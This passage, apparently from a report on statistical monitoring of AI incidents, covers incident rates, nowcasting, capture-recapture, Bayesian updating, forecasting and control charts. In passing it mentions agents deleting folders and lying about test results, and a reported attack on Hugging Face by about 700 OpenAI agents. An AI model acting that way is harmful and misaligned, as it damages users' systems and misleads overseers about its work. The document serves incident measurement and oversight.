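The simplest correction is to divide the incident count by the amount of use. For driverless cars in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. The reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated driverless miles rose from 57 million to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell by about 42 per cent, from 9.4 to 5.5.

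The crash counts are reliable, but the 2025 mileage is partly estimated because the industry's figures stopped in May. Mengesha and colleagues took the total mileage that Waymo, the largest operator, had reached by the end of the year and used its market share to scale that up to the whole industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49 and 68 per cent. Using only the 49 per cent estimate, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the 68 per cent estimate, it would be about 7.5. The rate falls in both cases, by more than half with the lower share and by a fifth with the higher one.

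The numerator and denominator must also cover the same activity. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. Because some of those incidents happened outside California, this rate is too high for the state. They found that the raw count stayed flat while the rate per mile declined, and they suggest that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. But the decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

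Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a proxy for exposure. They added up the stars (public bookmarks) that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every two years. Making a deepfake with a phone app adds nothing to this measure. Between February and September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. The adjusted risk was still close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the proxy grew faster than the number of deepfakes people made.

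### Filling in reports still to come

Recent periods seem to have fewer incidents because some of their reports haven't arrived yet. Nowcasting corrects for this by dividing the number of reports received so far by the share that normally arrives within the same time.

Suppose that half of the developer's reports arrive in the week of the incident, 30 per cent in the following week and 20 per cent in the week after that. At the end of week ten, reports sorted by the date of the incident look like this:

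| Week of the incident | Reports so far | Share that has normally arrived | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Nine | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| Ten | 10 | 50% | 20 |

Incidents appear to have halved in two weeks in the raw counts, but the corrected counts show no change. The correction also magnifies chance variation. Ten reports are compatible with an average from about 5 to 18, so the 95 per cent interval for week ten's expected final count runs from about 10 to 37.

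Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If a new reporting button means that 80 per cent of reports arrive in the first week, week ten will show 16 reports instead of 10. Dividing by the old 50 per cent gives an estimate of 32, which is 60 per cent above the true total of 20. A team can detect this error by checking whether the extra reports that its nowcast predicted arrive in later weeks.

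Delays in the public records change over time. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found lags of several years for many incidents from before 2019, but a median lag of one day for those after 2021. They calculated that the database captures 97.7 per cent of the later incidents within four months, and they multiplied the count for the most recent month by up to five.

Reporting delays for driverless cars have a much longer tail. The curve Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of about 17 days but implies that about 18 per cent of reports take longer than six months, where their correction stops. Many late reports are probably further articles about crashes already in the database. A nowcast of incidents needs the delay to the first report, because later articles about the same crash don't add to the count.

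### Adjusting for media attention

A burst of publicity can raise the reporting probability without any change in the incident rate. One way to correct for it is to measure publicity separately and estimate how strongly the count follows it. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes with a regression (a fitted equation) of the form

expected incidents = exposure × time trend × 1.88^attention

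Attention is the number of standard deviations by which Google searches for "deepfake" exceed their average. A month one standard deviation above average should have 88 per cent more recorded incidents than a month of average attention with the same exposure and trend. If that month has 15 recorded incidents, the adjusted count is 15/1.88, or about 8.

The factor of 1.88 is very uncertain (p = 0.121). Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the adjusted count could be from about 4 to 18. More data would narrow that interval but wouldn't show what causes what. People search for deepfakes partly because of real incidents, as happened after fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. When incidents cause the searches, the adjustment removes part of a real rise.

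The adjustments can also affect when a rise seems to begin. Raw deepfake counts surged in 2023, but after adjusting for exposure and attention, Abraham and colleagues found a lasting increase from March 2022. They used an algorithm that searches for shifts in the average level. The date is less certain than the increase itself, because when they made the algorithm more sensitive, it split the rise into two steps, in October 2021 and January 2023. Only the second step took the risk clearly above its long-run average.

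The OECD notes that coverage of AI incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about product launches and investment, even if incidents were rising. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, by their share of coverage. Since shares must add up to 100 per cent, a surge of stories about one theme lowers the other themes' shares even if those incidents occur just as often as before.

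### Estimating the unreported share

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose the first list contains n₁ incidents, the second n₂, and m appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n₂, estimates the share of all N incidents that the first list caught, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives

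N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

In an ordinary week, the developer has 20 user reports. Suppose a grader independently finds 32 true incidents, of which 8 are also among the user reports. The estimated total is 20 × 32 / 8 = 80, the same as the audit's estimate. The two lists together contain 44 different incidents, so about 36 are on neither. Because the overlap is only 8, the estimated total has a standard error of about 19 from chance alone.

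Independence means that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This often fails, since a deleted folder is easier for both users and graders to notice than a subtle lie about test results. If the overlap were 16 because obvious incidents were more likely to appear on both lists, the formula would give 40, half the true number. The estimate can also be too high. If users stop reporting incidents that the grader has already flagged to them, the overlap might fall to 4 and the estimate would double to 160. Poor record matching also raises the estimate, because it misses some of the overlap.

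The two public databases are a bad pair for this method because both rely on the news. Searching for chatbot self-harm cases, Mengesha and colleagues found six entries about individuals in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and three separate cases in the OECD monitor. If all three were among the six, the formula would give 6 × 3 / 3 = 6, which would imply that no case was missing. At best, the formula estimates how many cases were newsworthy enough to get into either database.

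A random audit is a much better second list, because random selection makes it independent of who reports what. As the previous section showed, though, an audit must be very large to find enough rare incidents.

Surveys of victims can also estimate the unreported share. Mengesha and colleagues cite US Federal Trade Commission research which found that about 4.8 per cent of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims for every complaint. They apply this factor to complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that often uses AI-generated media, and get about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. However, the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and because the factor is the same for both years, the estimate would rise with complaints even if victims had only become more willing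 to complain.

### A test against mandatory reports

California's collision reports for driverless cars provide a rare chance to check media-based counts against a more complete record. State law requires every company testing such cars to report a collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports month by month with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

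The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Shifting the media series to allow for late coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic and Mitigated", using the level and recent trend of each series. The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts found five in the collision reports. The media series contained the shifts in February 2021 and November 2024, but not those in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023.

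Part of this failure comes from small numbers. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random one in 15, the two series would correlate at only about 0.4 because so few collisions would be covered. The observed correlation is lower, so biased coverage probably matters as well. The database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which the state's collision reports don't cover.

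Media coverage can stay steady even when collisions fall sharply. In October 2023, a car operated by the company Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its service. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the average monthly count in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase could be chance, but the database did not show the fall in collisions. This makes it hard to accept Abraham and colleagues' reason for not adjusting the driverless-car series for media attention, which was that bursts of coverage are short and do not systematically bias reporting.

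#### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of informed experts can determine the phase from media reports, but that statistical models alone cannot. Their case study provides little evidence that a panel can, because they did not convene one. They read the reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say their reading recovered two of the most important shifts in the collision data.

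The shifts nearest to the dates they chose were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months away. If both count as matches, which is generous, they found two of the five shifts by reading, as many as the algorithm did. They had also already analysed the collision data, so they knew roughly what to look for.

Abraham and colleagues assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they attribute most changes in the number of incidents to changes in miles driven. This may be sensible for driverless cars, but it means the method can't detect a higher incident rate. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

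Expert reading could still help, because someone who reads the articles from October 2023 learns that Cruise took its cars off the road, which the monthly totals don't show. A fair test would have experts who had never seen the collision data commit to dates in advance, then score them and the algorithm by the same rule.

### Comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues attempt the easier task of estimating whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure each rose or fell between two periods, which gives four categories. A case is "Escalating" if both rose, "Receding" if both fell, "Mitigating" if exposure rose but harm per unit fell, and "Concentrating" if exposure fell but harm per unit rose. They label a case "Unclassifiable" if the data cannot support an answer.

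In the study of chatbots and self-harm described earlier, exposure grew by a factor of about 3 while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, which gave "Mitigating" its weight of 58.6 per cent.

The exposure estimate applies OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15 per cent for suicidal planning to the weekly number of American users of any company's chatbot, for every month from January 2024. The harm estimate multiplies exposure by the share of replies that were undesirable.

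The 0.15 per cent figure therefore affects both totals and cancels when one is divided by the other. If the true figure for 2024 had been half as large, exposure would have risen sixfold and harm 3.3-fold, but harm per conversation would have fallen by the same proportion. Errors in the number of users mostly cancel too.

The fall depends almost entirely on the assumed share of undesirable replies. Mengesha and colleagues assumed 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. They derived these shares from OpenAI's tests of successive models on challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes. A model that fails 60 per cent of difficult tests may fail in a much smaller share of ordinary conversations, so the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 could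 be much too high. The downward trend is more reliable, provided that the newer models also gave better replies in ordinary use.

The result also holds under the pessimistic assumption that other companies had 40 per cent of the conversations after July 2025 and made no improvement. The total for 2025 would then rise to about 5.3 million harmful conversations, or 44 per cent of exposure, still well below the 60 per cent assumed for 2024.

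Mengesha and colleagues calculated the 58.6 per cent weight for "Mitigating" by simulating many possible values for harm and exposure in each year. With their inputs, exposure almost always rose, while harm per conversation fell in about 82 per cent of simulations and rose in about 14 per cent. They subtracted the second figure from the first, divided the resulting figure of roughly 69 per cent among the four categories, and assigned the rest to "Unclassifiable". The weight is therefore not the probability that "Mitigating" is correct, although it is easy to read it that way.

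The result is sensitive to the assumed error in each harm estimate, a factor of two that they describe as rough. With a factor of 1.5, the weight on "Mitigating" would be about 79 per cent, and with a factor of three, about 39 per cent. The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, even though the harm estimate is built from the exposure estimate, so errors that would cancel in reality add to the simulated uncertainty.

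#### When reporting bias changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If the developer's reports triple while traffic and the reporting probability stay the same, its incidents have tripled, whether that probability is one in four or one in five. But if the probability rises from one in four to three in eight over the same period, incidents have only doubled.

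The bias in news-based counts may well have changed between 2024 and 2025. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for monitor entries from before November 2024, so the rise from 8 to 77 chatbot entries spans a change in how the monitor finds incidents. Lawsuits over suicides had also given journalists a reason to look for similar cases. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations avoid this problem because they don't depend on news reports, but they rely on OpenAI having tested its old and new models in the same way.

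Comparing 2025 with 2026 will be even harder, because new legal reporting duties and a wave of disclosures by AI laboratories both affect what reaches the public record.

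## Revising the rate when reporting is unchanged

Suppose the developer checks the 60 reports from week eleven and finds that all are genuine and recent, and that one incident in four still becomes a report. The expected rate for week twelve is still unclear, because the first ten weeks averaged 20 reports and only week eleven had 60. A sensible estimate is between 20 and 60 reports a week, depending on how much weight the earlier weeks still deserve.

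### The gamma-Poisson update

The usual way to combine old and new counts starts with a gamma distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of a rate. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a number of past reports and the exposure that produced them, and its mean is a/b. If reports follow a Poisson distribution, updating only takes addition:

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + new reports, b + new exposure)

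*On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) gives this rule for a single period, where the new exposure is 1. If the developer measures exposure in weeks of 1,000,000 sessions, its 200 reports in ten weeks give Gamma(200, 10), with a mean of 20. Adding the 60 reports from week eleven gives Gamma(260, 11), with a mean of 23.6 reports a week. That is about 95 incidents a week, or 9.5 per 100,000 sessions. If traffic had doubled in week eleven, the new exposure would be 2 and the mean would be 260/12, or 21.7.

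The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean, with weight 10, and the new count, with weight 1. A developer that gave its history only as much weight as one week of data would start from Gamma(20, 1), which has the same mean of 20. The same 60 reports would change this to Gamma(80, 2), with a mean of 40.

Frequentist estimates, which use no prior, differ just as widely depending on which weeks they include:

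| Estimate | Reports a week | 95% interval | Incidents per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior worth ten weeks, Gamma(200, 10) | 23.6 | 20.9 to 26.6 | 9.5 |
| Prior worth one week, Gamma(20, 1) | 40 | 31.7 to 49.2 | 16 |
| All eleven weeks pooled, no prior | 23.6 | 20.9 to 26.7 | 9.5 |
| Week eleven alone, no prior | 60 | 45.8 to 77.2 | 24 |

The choice between Bayesian and frequentist methods hardly matters here. The estimates differ because of how much history goes into them.

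### How a long history absorbs a surprise

The interval from the ten-week prior contains neither 20, the old average, nor 60, the new count. If the rate was 20 for ten weeks and then jumped to 60, the formula gives a rate that was not true in any week. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) describes the same problem in models with normal distributions, where the posterior lies between the prior and the data and is consistent with neither.

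The team can't see this in the result. The standard deviation of the estimate was 1.41 reports per week before week eleven and is 1.47 after it, so the developer appears almost as sure of the rate as before. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) attributes this "false sense of certainty" to the averaging, which cancels the conflict without widening the posterior.

The formula's answer of 23.6 is right if one constant rate produced all eleven weeks. But a constant rate near 20 would practically never produce a week with 60 reports, so that assumption is more suspect than the old average. Keeping the assumption also makes the estimate slow to change. If reports stay at 60 a week, the estimate takes ten such weeks to reach 40 and thirty to reach 50 with the ten-week prior, compared with one and three weeks with the one-week prior.

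A team can reveal the conflict by running the update with several priors. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) does this for the lifetimes of machine components, varying both the prior mean and the prior strength. The developer could use every prior with a mean between 18 and 22 reports a week and a strength between one and ten weeks. An ordinary week with 20 reports would then give estimates from 18.2 to 21.8, while week eleven would give estimates from 21.8 to 41. The wider range shows that the estimate now depends on how much the team trusts the past data.

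### Giving old data less weight

The simplest remedy is to count each old report, and the exposure behind it, as less than one. With a weight w between 0 and 1,

estimate = (w × old reports + new reports) / (w × old exposure + new exposure)

Halving the weight of the ten old weeks gives (100 + 60) / (5 + 1), or 26.7. A weight of 0.1 gives 40, the same result as the one-week prior, and a weight of 0 gives 60.

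Statisticians call this a power prior because, in the general version, they raise the likelihood of the old data to the power w. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) works out the Poisson case, where this multiplies both the old count and the old exposure by w. The old data then count as about w times as many observations, so with a weight of 0.5, ten weeks of data count as about five.

A fixed weight suits a known change of limited size, such as a new system prompt on the same model. The team should choose the weight before seeing the new count. Otherwise, the team can pick almost any estimate between 23.6 and 60 and find a weight to justify it.

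An alternative is to give w a prior of its own and estimate it from the data. This works well when the old and new data conflict but poorly when they agree. If every w from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, the 60 reports lower its average to about 0.01, and the estimate rises to about 57. But if week eleven had brought exactly 20 reports, the average w would have risen only from 0.5 to about 0.54. More data would not fix this. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved for a broad class of regression models that the estimated weight goes to zero if the two data sets differ at all, but does not go to one when they match. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise concludes that this method can discount the old data completely but cannot pool them completely with the new data.

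Shen suggests choosing a prior on w that encourages borrowing when old and new data agree and limits it when they conflict. Such priors are often very different from the uniform one. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a single best weight for prediction, which does equal 1 when the data sets fully agree.

A mixed prior is easier to set up. Suppose the developer puts 95 per cent of its belief on Gamma(200, 10), which is based on the history, and 5 per cent on Gamma(2, 0.1), which has the same mean but is much wider. After a week with 30 reports, 93 per cent of the belief stays on the first distribution and the estimate is 21.5. After a week with 60, practically all of it moves to the second and the estimate is 56. The history therefore limits how far a small surprise moves the estimate, but has little effect after a large one. This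 is sensible only if the reporting probability is still one in four.

### Letting the rate drift

Incident rates also move gradually, as users find new tasks for an agent or learn what it does badly. A drifting-rate model allows for this by weakening the history a little every week. With a discount factor δ (delta) just below 1, the update becomes

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(δa + new reports, δb + new exposure)

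Multiplying a and b by the same discount factor δ widens the distribution without changing its mean. A report from five weeks ago has been discounted five times, so the estimate eventually reflects about 1/(1 − δ) weeks of data. The table assumes the developer had used each discount factor for a long time before week eleven.

| Discount factor | Memory | Estimate after one week at 60 | Weeks at 60 needed to reach 50 | Standard deviation from chance while the true average stays at 20 |
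|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 24 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 weeks | 28 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 40 | 2 | 2.6 |

A low factor makes the estimate respond quickly to real changes, but also to noise. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) used a factor of 0.5 for yearly immigration to the United States from 1820 to 1960, which swung so widely that a slower model would have missed its peaks. For a developer that receives 12 to 29 reports in an ordinary week, a factor of 0.5 would move the estimate up or down by two or three reports each week even when the underlying rate had not changed.

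#### Loosening the model after a surprise

In *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016) varied how quickly they revised their rates. They modelled the number of readers moving between parts of the Fox News website in each half minute, normally with base discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99. At every step, they also calculated how probable the new count would be with a factor of about 0.1, which gives a forecast with the same mean but a much wider spread. If the count was at least ten times more probable under the wider forecast, they set the count aside as a possible outlier and used the low factor for the next step.

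With a normal factor of 0.9, the developer would apply this rule to any week with 38 or more reports, and 60 reports are about 70,000 times more probable under the wide forecast. The developer would leave the 60 out, cut the history to Gamma(18, 0.9), and wait for week twelve. The estimate would then be 20 if that week brought 20 reports, or 41 if it brought another 60.

The rule also adds up weaker evidence over several steps, so it can catch a drift too slow to show in any single count. In one of the website series, from the home page to world news, a sudden upswing triggered three interventions within a few minutes, and gradual drift triggered two more later. Chen and colleagues add that in real use people should do much more than let the model adjust itself. This applies even more to incidents, because setting aside one observation loses half a minute of data on a news site but a week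 of data at the developer. A team that monitors severe harm should keep the surprising count in the estimate while it investigates.

A different model suits rates that stay flat for long periods and then jump. *Locally Adaptive Shrinkage Priors for Trends and Breaks in Count Time Series* (2023) describes a model that allows mostly smooth trends with occasional abrupt breaks. For weekly power cuts in three Massachusetts townships, its estimates were smooth, while those from a more conventional drifting model followed individual data points too closely.

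A developer with several products can use the incident counts from each to help estimate the rates of the others. *Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data* (2016) gives each series of counts its own fixed rate and multiplies all the rates by one drifting factor, which is updated using every count. This works if the same cause, such as a change to a shared model, affects all the products. If only the coding agent has become worse, the shared factor will carry part of the rise in its rate over to the estimates for products that have not changed.

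### Borrowing across model versions

An incident rate is most likely to jump when a new model is released. OpenAI's rates typically varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring ones, but the largest changes that Williams and colleagues measured between deployments exceeded the largest within one. For example, replies flagged for extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A drifting rate with a high discount factor therefore fits the weeks between releases, but at a release the statistical model should allow the rate to change more.

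Partial pooling treats each version's rate as a draw from a common distribution. The more similar the past versions' rates, the narrower that distribution is and the more the new version's estimate relies on them. A rough way to do this is to find the gamma distribution whose mean and variance match the old rates, then use it as the prior for the new version's rate.

The table applies this to two of the categories Williams and colleagues tracked, assuming that the first 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies were flagged at the rate the study eventually found.

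| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Replies the prior is worth | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 12,000 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 228,000 | 13.7 | 11.2 |

The old versions' hate rates differ so much that the 100,000 new replies almost entirely determine the new estimate. Their violence rates are similar, so the violence estimate stays closer to their average of 10.1. As more GPT-5.4 replies arrive, both estimates approach the model's own rates. However, three versions are very few for estimating a spread, and this shortcut ignores chance error in the old rates. A full hierarchical model also puts a prior on the parameters of the common distribution, which makes the borrowing from old versions more cautious.

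Alternatively, a team can give each old version its own weight, as the statistical package described in *hdbayes* (2025) allows. The team might weight last month's model at 0.5 and the one before it at 0.1. This is useful when the team knows something that isn't visible in the rates, such as that the newest model shares most of its training with only one of the older ones.

#### When the new version is supposed to be better

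*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the old version's record can be an optimistic prior for the new version, even if the new version is certainly no worse. This prior seems cautious because developers usually believe that a new version is safer.

Reusing an old system's prior for an improved system can make the estimated failure rate too low, because the improvement can make failures rarer and so harder to detect in testing. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10 uses, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 uses. The new system then passes 100 tests without a failure. A system that fails once in 10 uses would almost never do that, so someone who used the old prior would expect about one failure in 376,000 uses. But a system that fails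 once in 100 uses passes 100 tests 37 per cent of the time, so the correct expectation is about one failure in 370 uses.

Uncertainty about the improvement matters even more. If the old failure probability is known to be p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, Littlewood and colleagues show that the expected failure probability before any testing could be as high as 1 − (1 − p) × c. For p = 8 in 100,000 and c = 90 per cent, that is about 10 per cent, because the remaining 10 per cent could be the probability that the new system fails every time. Few developers would plan around such an extreme case, but it shows that a good record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one until the team has some evidence that the two are alike.

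They also criticise hierarchical models because assessors must state beliefs about how the reliabilities of many systems relate, which is hard to do honestly, and must show that the systems and their uses are similar enough to compare. A chatbot that has gained access to a user's email since the last release is probably too different from the earlier version to compare.

### Forecasting yearly counts by regression

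Forecasting several years ahead requires a trend as well as a current rate. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident forecasting as established in other safety-critical fields, while AI incident analysis is still at an early stage.

One group of forecasters fitted a Poisson regression to yearly totals in the AI Incident Database, with a break in the trend at 2021. Its core has the form

log(expected incidents) = level + slope × year + extra slope × years since 2021

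where the last term is zero before 2021. Because the equation predicts the logarithm, a constant slope means a constant percentage growth each year. The model also gave recent years more weight and prevented the forecast from falling in its first year. It predicted 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for the last figure.

Modeling a break means assuming that growth changed once, at a known date, and that the new growth rate will last. It doesn't explain why growth changed. If growth changed in 2021 because more people began using AI, the trend may flatten as adoption slows. If it changed because journalists and volunteer editors became more active, the forecast in effect assumes that their effort will keep growing until 2030. The forecasters assumed stable reporting, but the history of the database makes that doubtful.

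The model's designers tested it by hiding the most recent years and predicting each from the earlier ones. It predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024; the actual counts were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule based on the last three years and their average growth, although the simple rule was closer in 2023. These results overstate the model's accuracy, because its designers knew about the surge after 2021 when they chose where to put the break. They also tuned the width of the intervals on the same three years, so finding all three outcomes inside the intervals is not an independent check.

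The year 2025 provides a better test. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 incidents, so the forecast of 302 was 17 per cent too low. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the data, since the forecasters' total for 2024 was 215 and the AI Index had 233. Scaling the forecast up by that ratio gives 327, which is still 10 per cent too low. This was not a demanding test, though. Booth reports that the database had passed its 2024 total by October 2025, and extending that pace to December would have given at least 280.

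*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) forecast monthly counts in the OECD's monitor with exponential smoothing. Like the drifting-rate model, this method gives older data steadily less weight. The forecast reaches about 1,000 incidents and hazards a month by 2030 in its average scenario and more than 2,500 in its worst case. The monitor's peak of 435 in January 2026 is compatible with either path. The forecast is also hard to score fairly because its data end in October 2024 and the OECD changed how it collects entries the following month.

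Forecasters on Good Judgment Open (2026), a public prediction site, estimated how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD would record from February to May 2026. The OECD had recorded 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. Growth at the same rate would give about 180 in 2026, but in February 2026 the forecasters gave only a 2 per cent probability to 165 or more and a 72.5 per cent probability to the range from 105 to 134. They expected growth to slow sharply, which a regression with a fixed growth rate cannot predict.

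The choice of date can reverse a fitted trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the trend in driverless-car incidents fell when they arranged the incidents by report date but rose when they used incident date. By incident date, the expected count grew by 44 per cent every 37 months (95 per cent interval 11 to 87 per cent), or about 12 per cent a year. They attribute the rise to wider deployment and better reporting, so even with the correct dates, the trend does not show that the cars became more dangerous per mile.

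## Testing whether a rise is more than chance

The methods in the previous section revise the rate a little every week, even when the counts are only varying as usual. An alarm is meant to go off only when a count is too far from the baseline to be explained by chance. The team sets a limit in advance and investigates when the count crosses it. A lower limit catches real rises sooner but gives more false alarms, and how many more depends on how much the count varies when nothing has changed.

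### How unlikely 60 reports are

If reports arrive independently and average 20 a week, the Poisson distribution gives a week with 60 or more a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. A different test would hardly change this. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, a paper on spotting gamma-ray bursts in photon counts, use the likelihood ratio statistic

2 × [count × ln(count / expected) − (count − expected)]

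and treat its square root as a number of standard deviations. For 60 reports the statistic is 51.8, or 7.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 3 in 10 trillion.

Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review of disease surveillance methods, reports that many surveillance series are overdispersed and describes a model whose variance is a multiple of the mean. The Poisson distribution fixes that multiple at 1. A common alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which describes counts whose underlying average varies from week to week. With a mean of 20 and a variance of 80, the probability of 60 or more reports in a week is about 7 in 10,000, or once in 28 years. That is over a billion times the Poisson probability.

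The type of clustering matters as well as the amount:

| How reports arrive | Variance ÷ mean | Chance of 60 or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 4 in 10 trillion |
| In independent batches of four | 4 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Negative binomial | 4 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Independently, plus a batch of 40 about once a year | 2.5 | 1 in 100 |

Occasional large batches add less variance than the negative binomial but make a week with 60 reports about 15 times more likely. A team therefore learns more from examining how its past reports clustered than from choosing between tests.

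Ten weeks of history is too short to measure overdispersion well. Even if the developer's weekly counts had a variance equal to their mean, a rough 95 per cent interval for the true variance-to-mean ratio would run from about 0.5 to 3.3. A fault that occurs once a year would probably not appear in those ten weeks.

### Why AI incidents cluster, and what to count

A faulty release reaches every user at once, and many people may copy the same prompt template. Developers also run thousands of copies of one agent, which share any flaw and sometimes influence each other. Within a conversation, an early mistake affects what follows. Xie therefore argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that statisticians should analyse whole interaction histories instead of treating each prompt and reply as a separate observation.

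One way to reduce clustering is to group all reports with the same cause into one episode and count episodes instead. If 41 of the 60 reports in week eleven came from one template and the other 19 were unrelated, the developer had 20 episodes that week. The developer would need to recount the baseline in the same way, because some of the 200 earlier reports may also have shared a cause.

Episode counts suit Poisson limits better, but they ignore size. The attack on Hugging Face was one episode, although Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators put the number of attacking agents at about 700, up from one or two in earlier accounts. That revision would have sharply raised a count of agents without changing the count of episodes. A developer can use episodes for its alarm and record the number of agents or sessions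 in each episode separately. It needs a written rule for grouping reports into episodes, because staff who group them after seeing a high count can make almost any rise disappear. Grouping also takes time, and 41 reports with a common cause will look like 41 episodes until somebody finds that cause.

### Control charts

A control chart plots each week's count against limits calculated from a baseline period. In the standard version, the limits lie a chosen number of standard deviations, usually three, above and below the baseline mean. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies this version to groups of AI agents. If reports are independent and average 20 a week, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.47, so the upper limit is 33.4 and a week with 34 or more reports sets off the alarm.

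*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) evaluates such charts by their average run length, the mean number of plotted points before the first alarm. If the average number of weekly reports doesn't change, this chart's average run length is about 370 weeks, or seven years. If the variance is four times the mean, 8 per cent of ordinary weeks reach 34 reports, and a false alarm occurs every 13 weeks on average. To restore the seven-year interval, the alarm level must be raised from 34 reports to 53.

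The higher limit makes real changes harder to detect. With independent reports and an alarm at 34, the chart has an 85 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 40 reports a week in the first week. With clustered reports and an alarm at 53, the chance is about 16 per cent each week, so detection takes about six weeks on average.

If traffic changes, the team should recalculate the expected count. With 2,000,000 sessions, the team would expect 40 reports and set the upper limit at 40 + 3 × √40, or about 59. A week with 60 reports would barely exceed the limit.

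Control charts are good at catching large, sudden jumps but slow to catch small, lasting rises, because they test each week's count separately. A rise from 20 to 25 reports a week would take about 20 weeks to set off the alarm at 34, even if the reports were independent.

The limit also depends on the estimated baseline. The 95 per cent interval for the developer's average runs from about 17 to 23 reports a week. If the true average is 22, the alarm at 34 will give a false alarm every 95 weeks on average, compared with every 2,000 weeks if it is 18. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, simulated this problem for the cumulative sum charts described below. When they treated the estimated baseline as exact, the true average time between false alarms fell short of the target in 40 to 60 per cent of cases.

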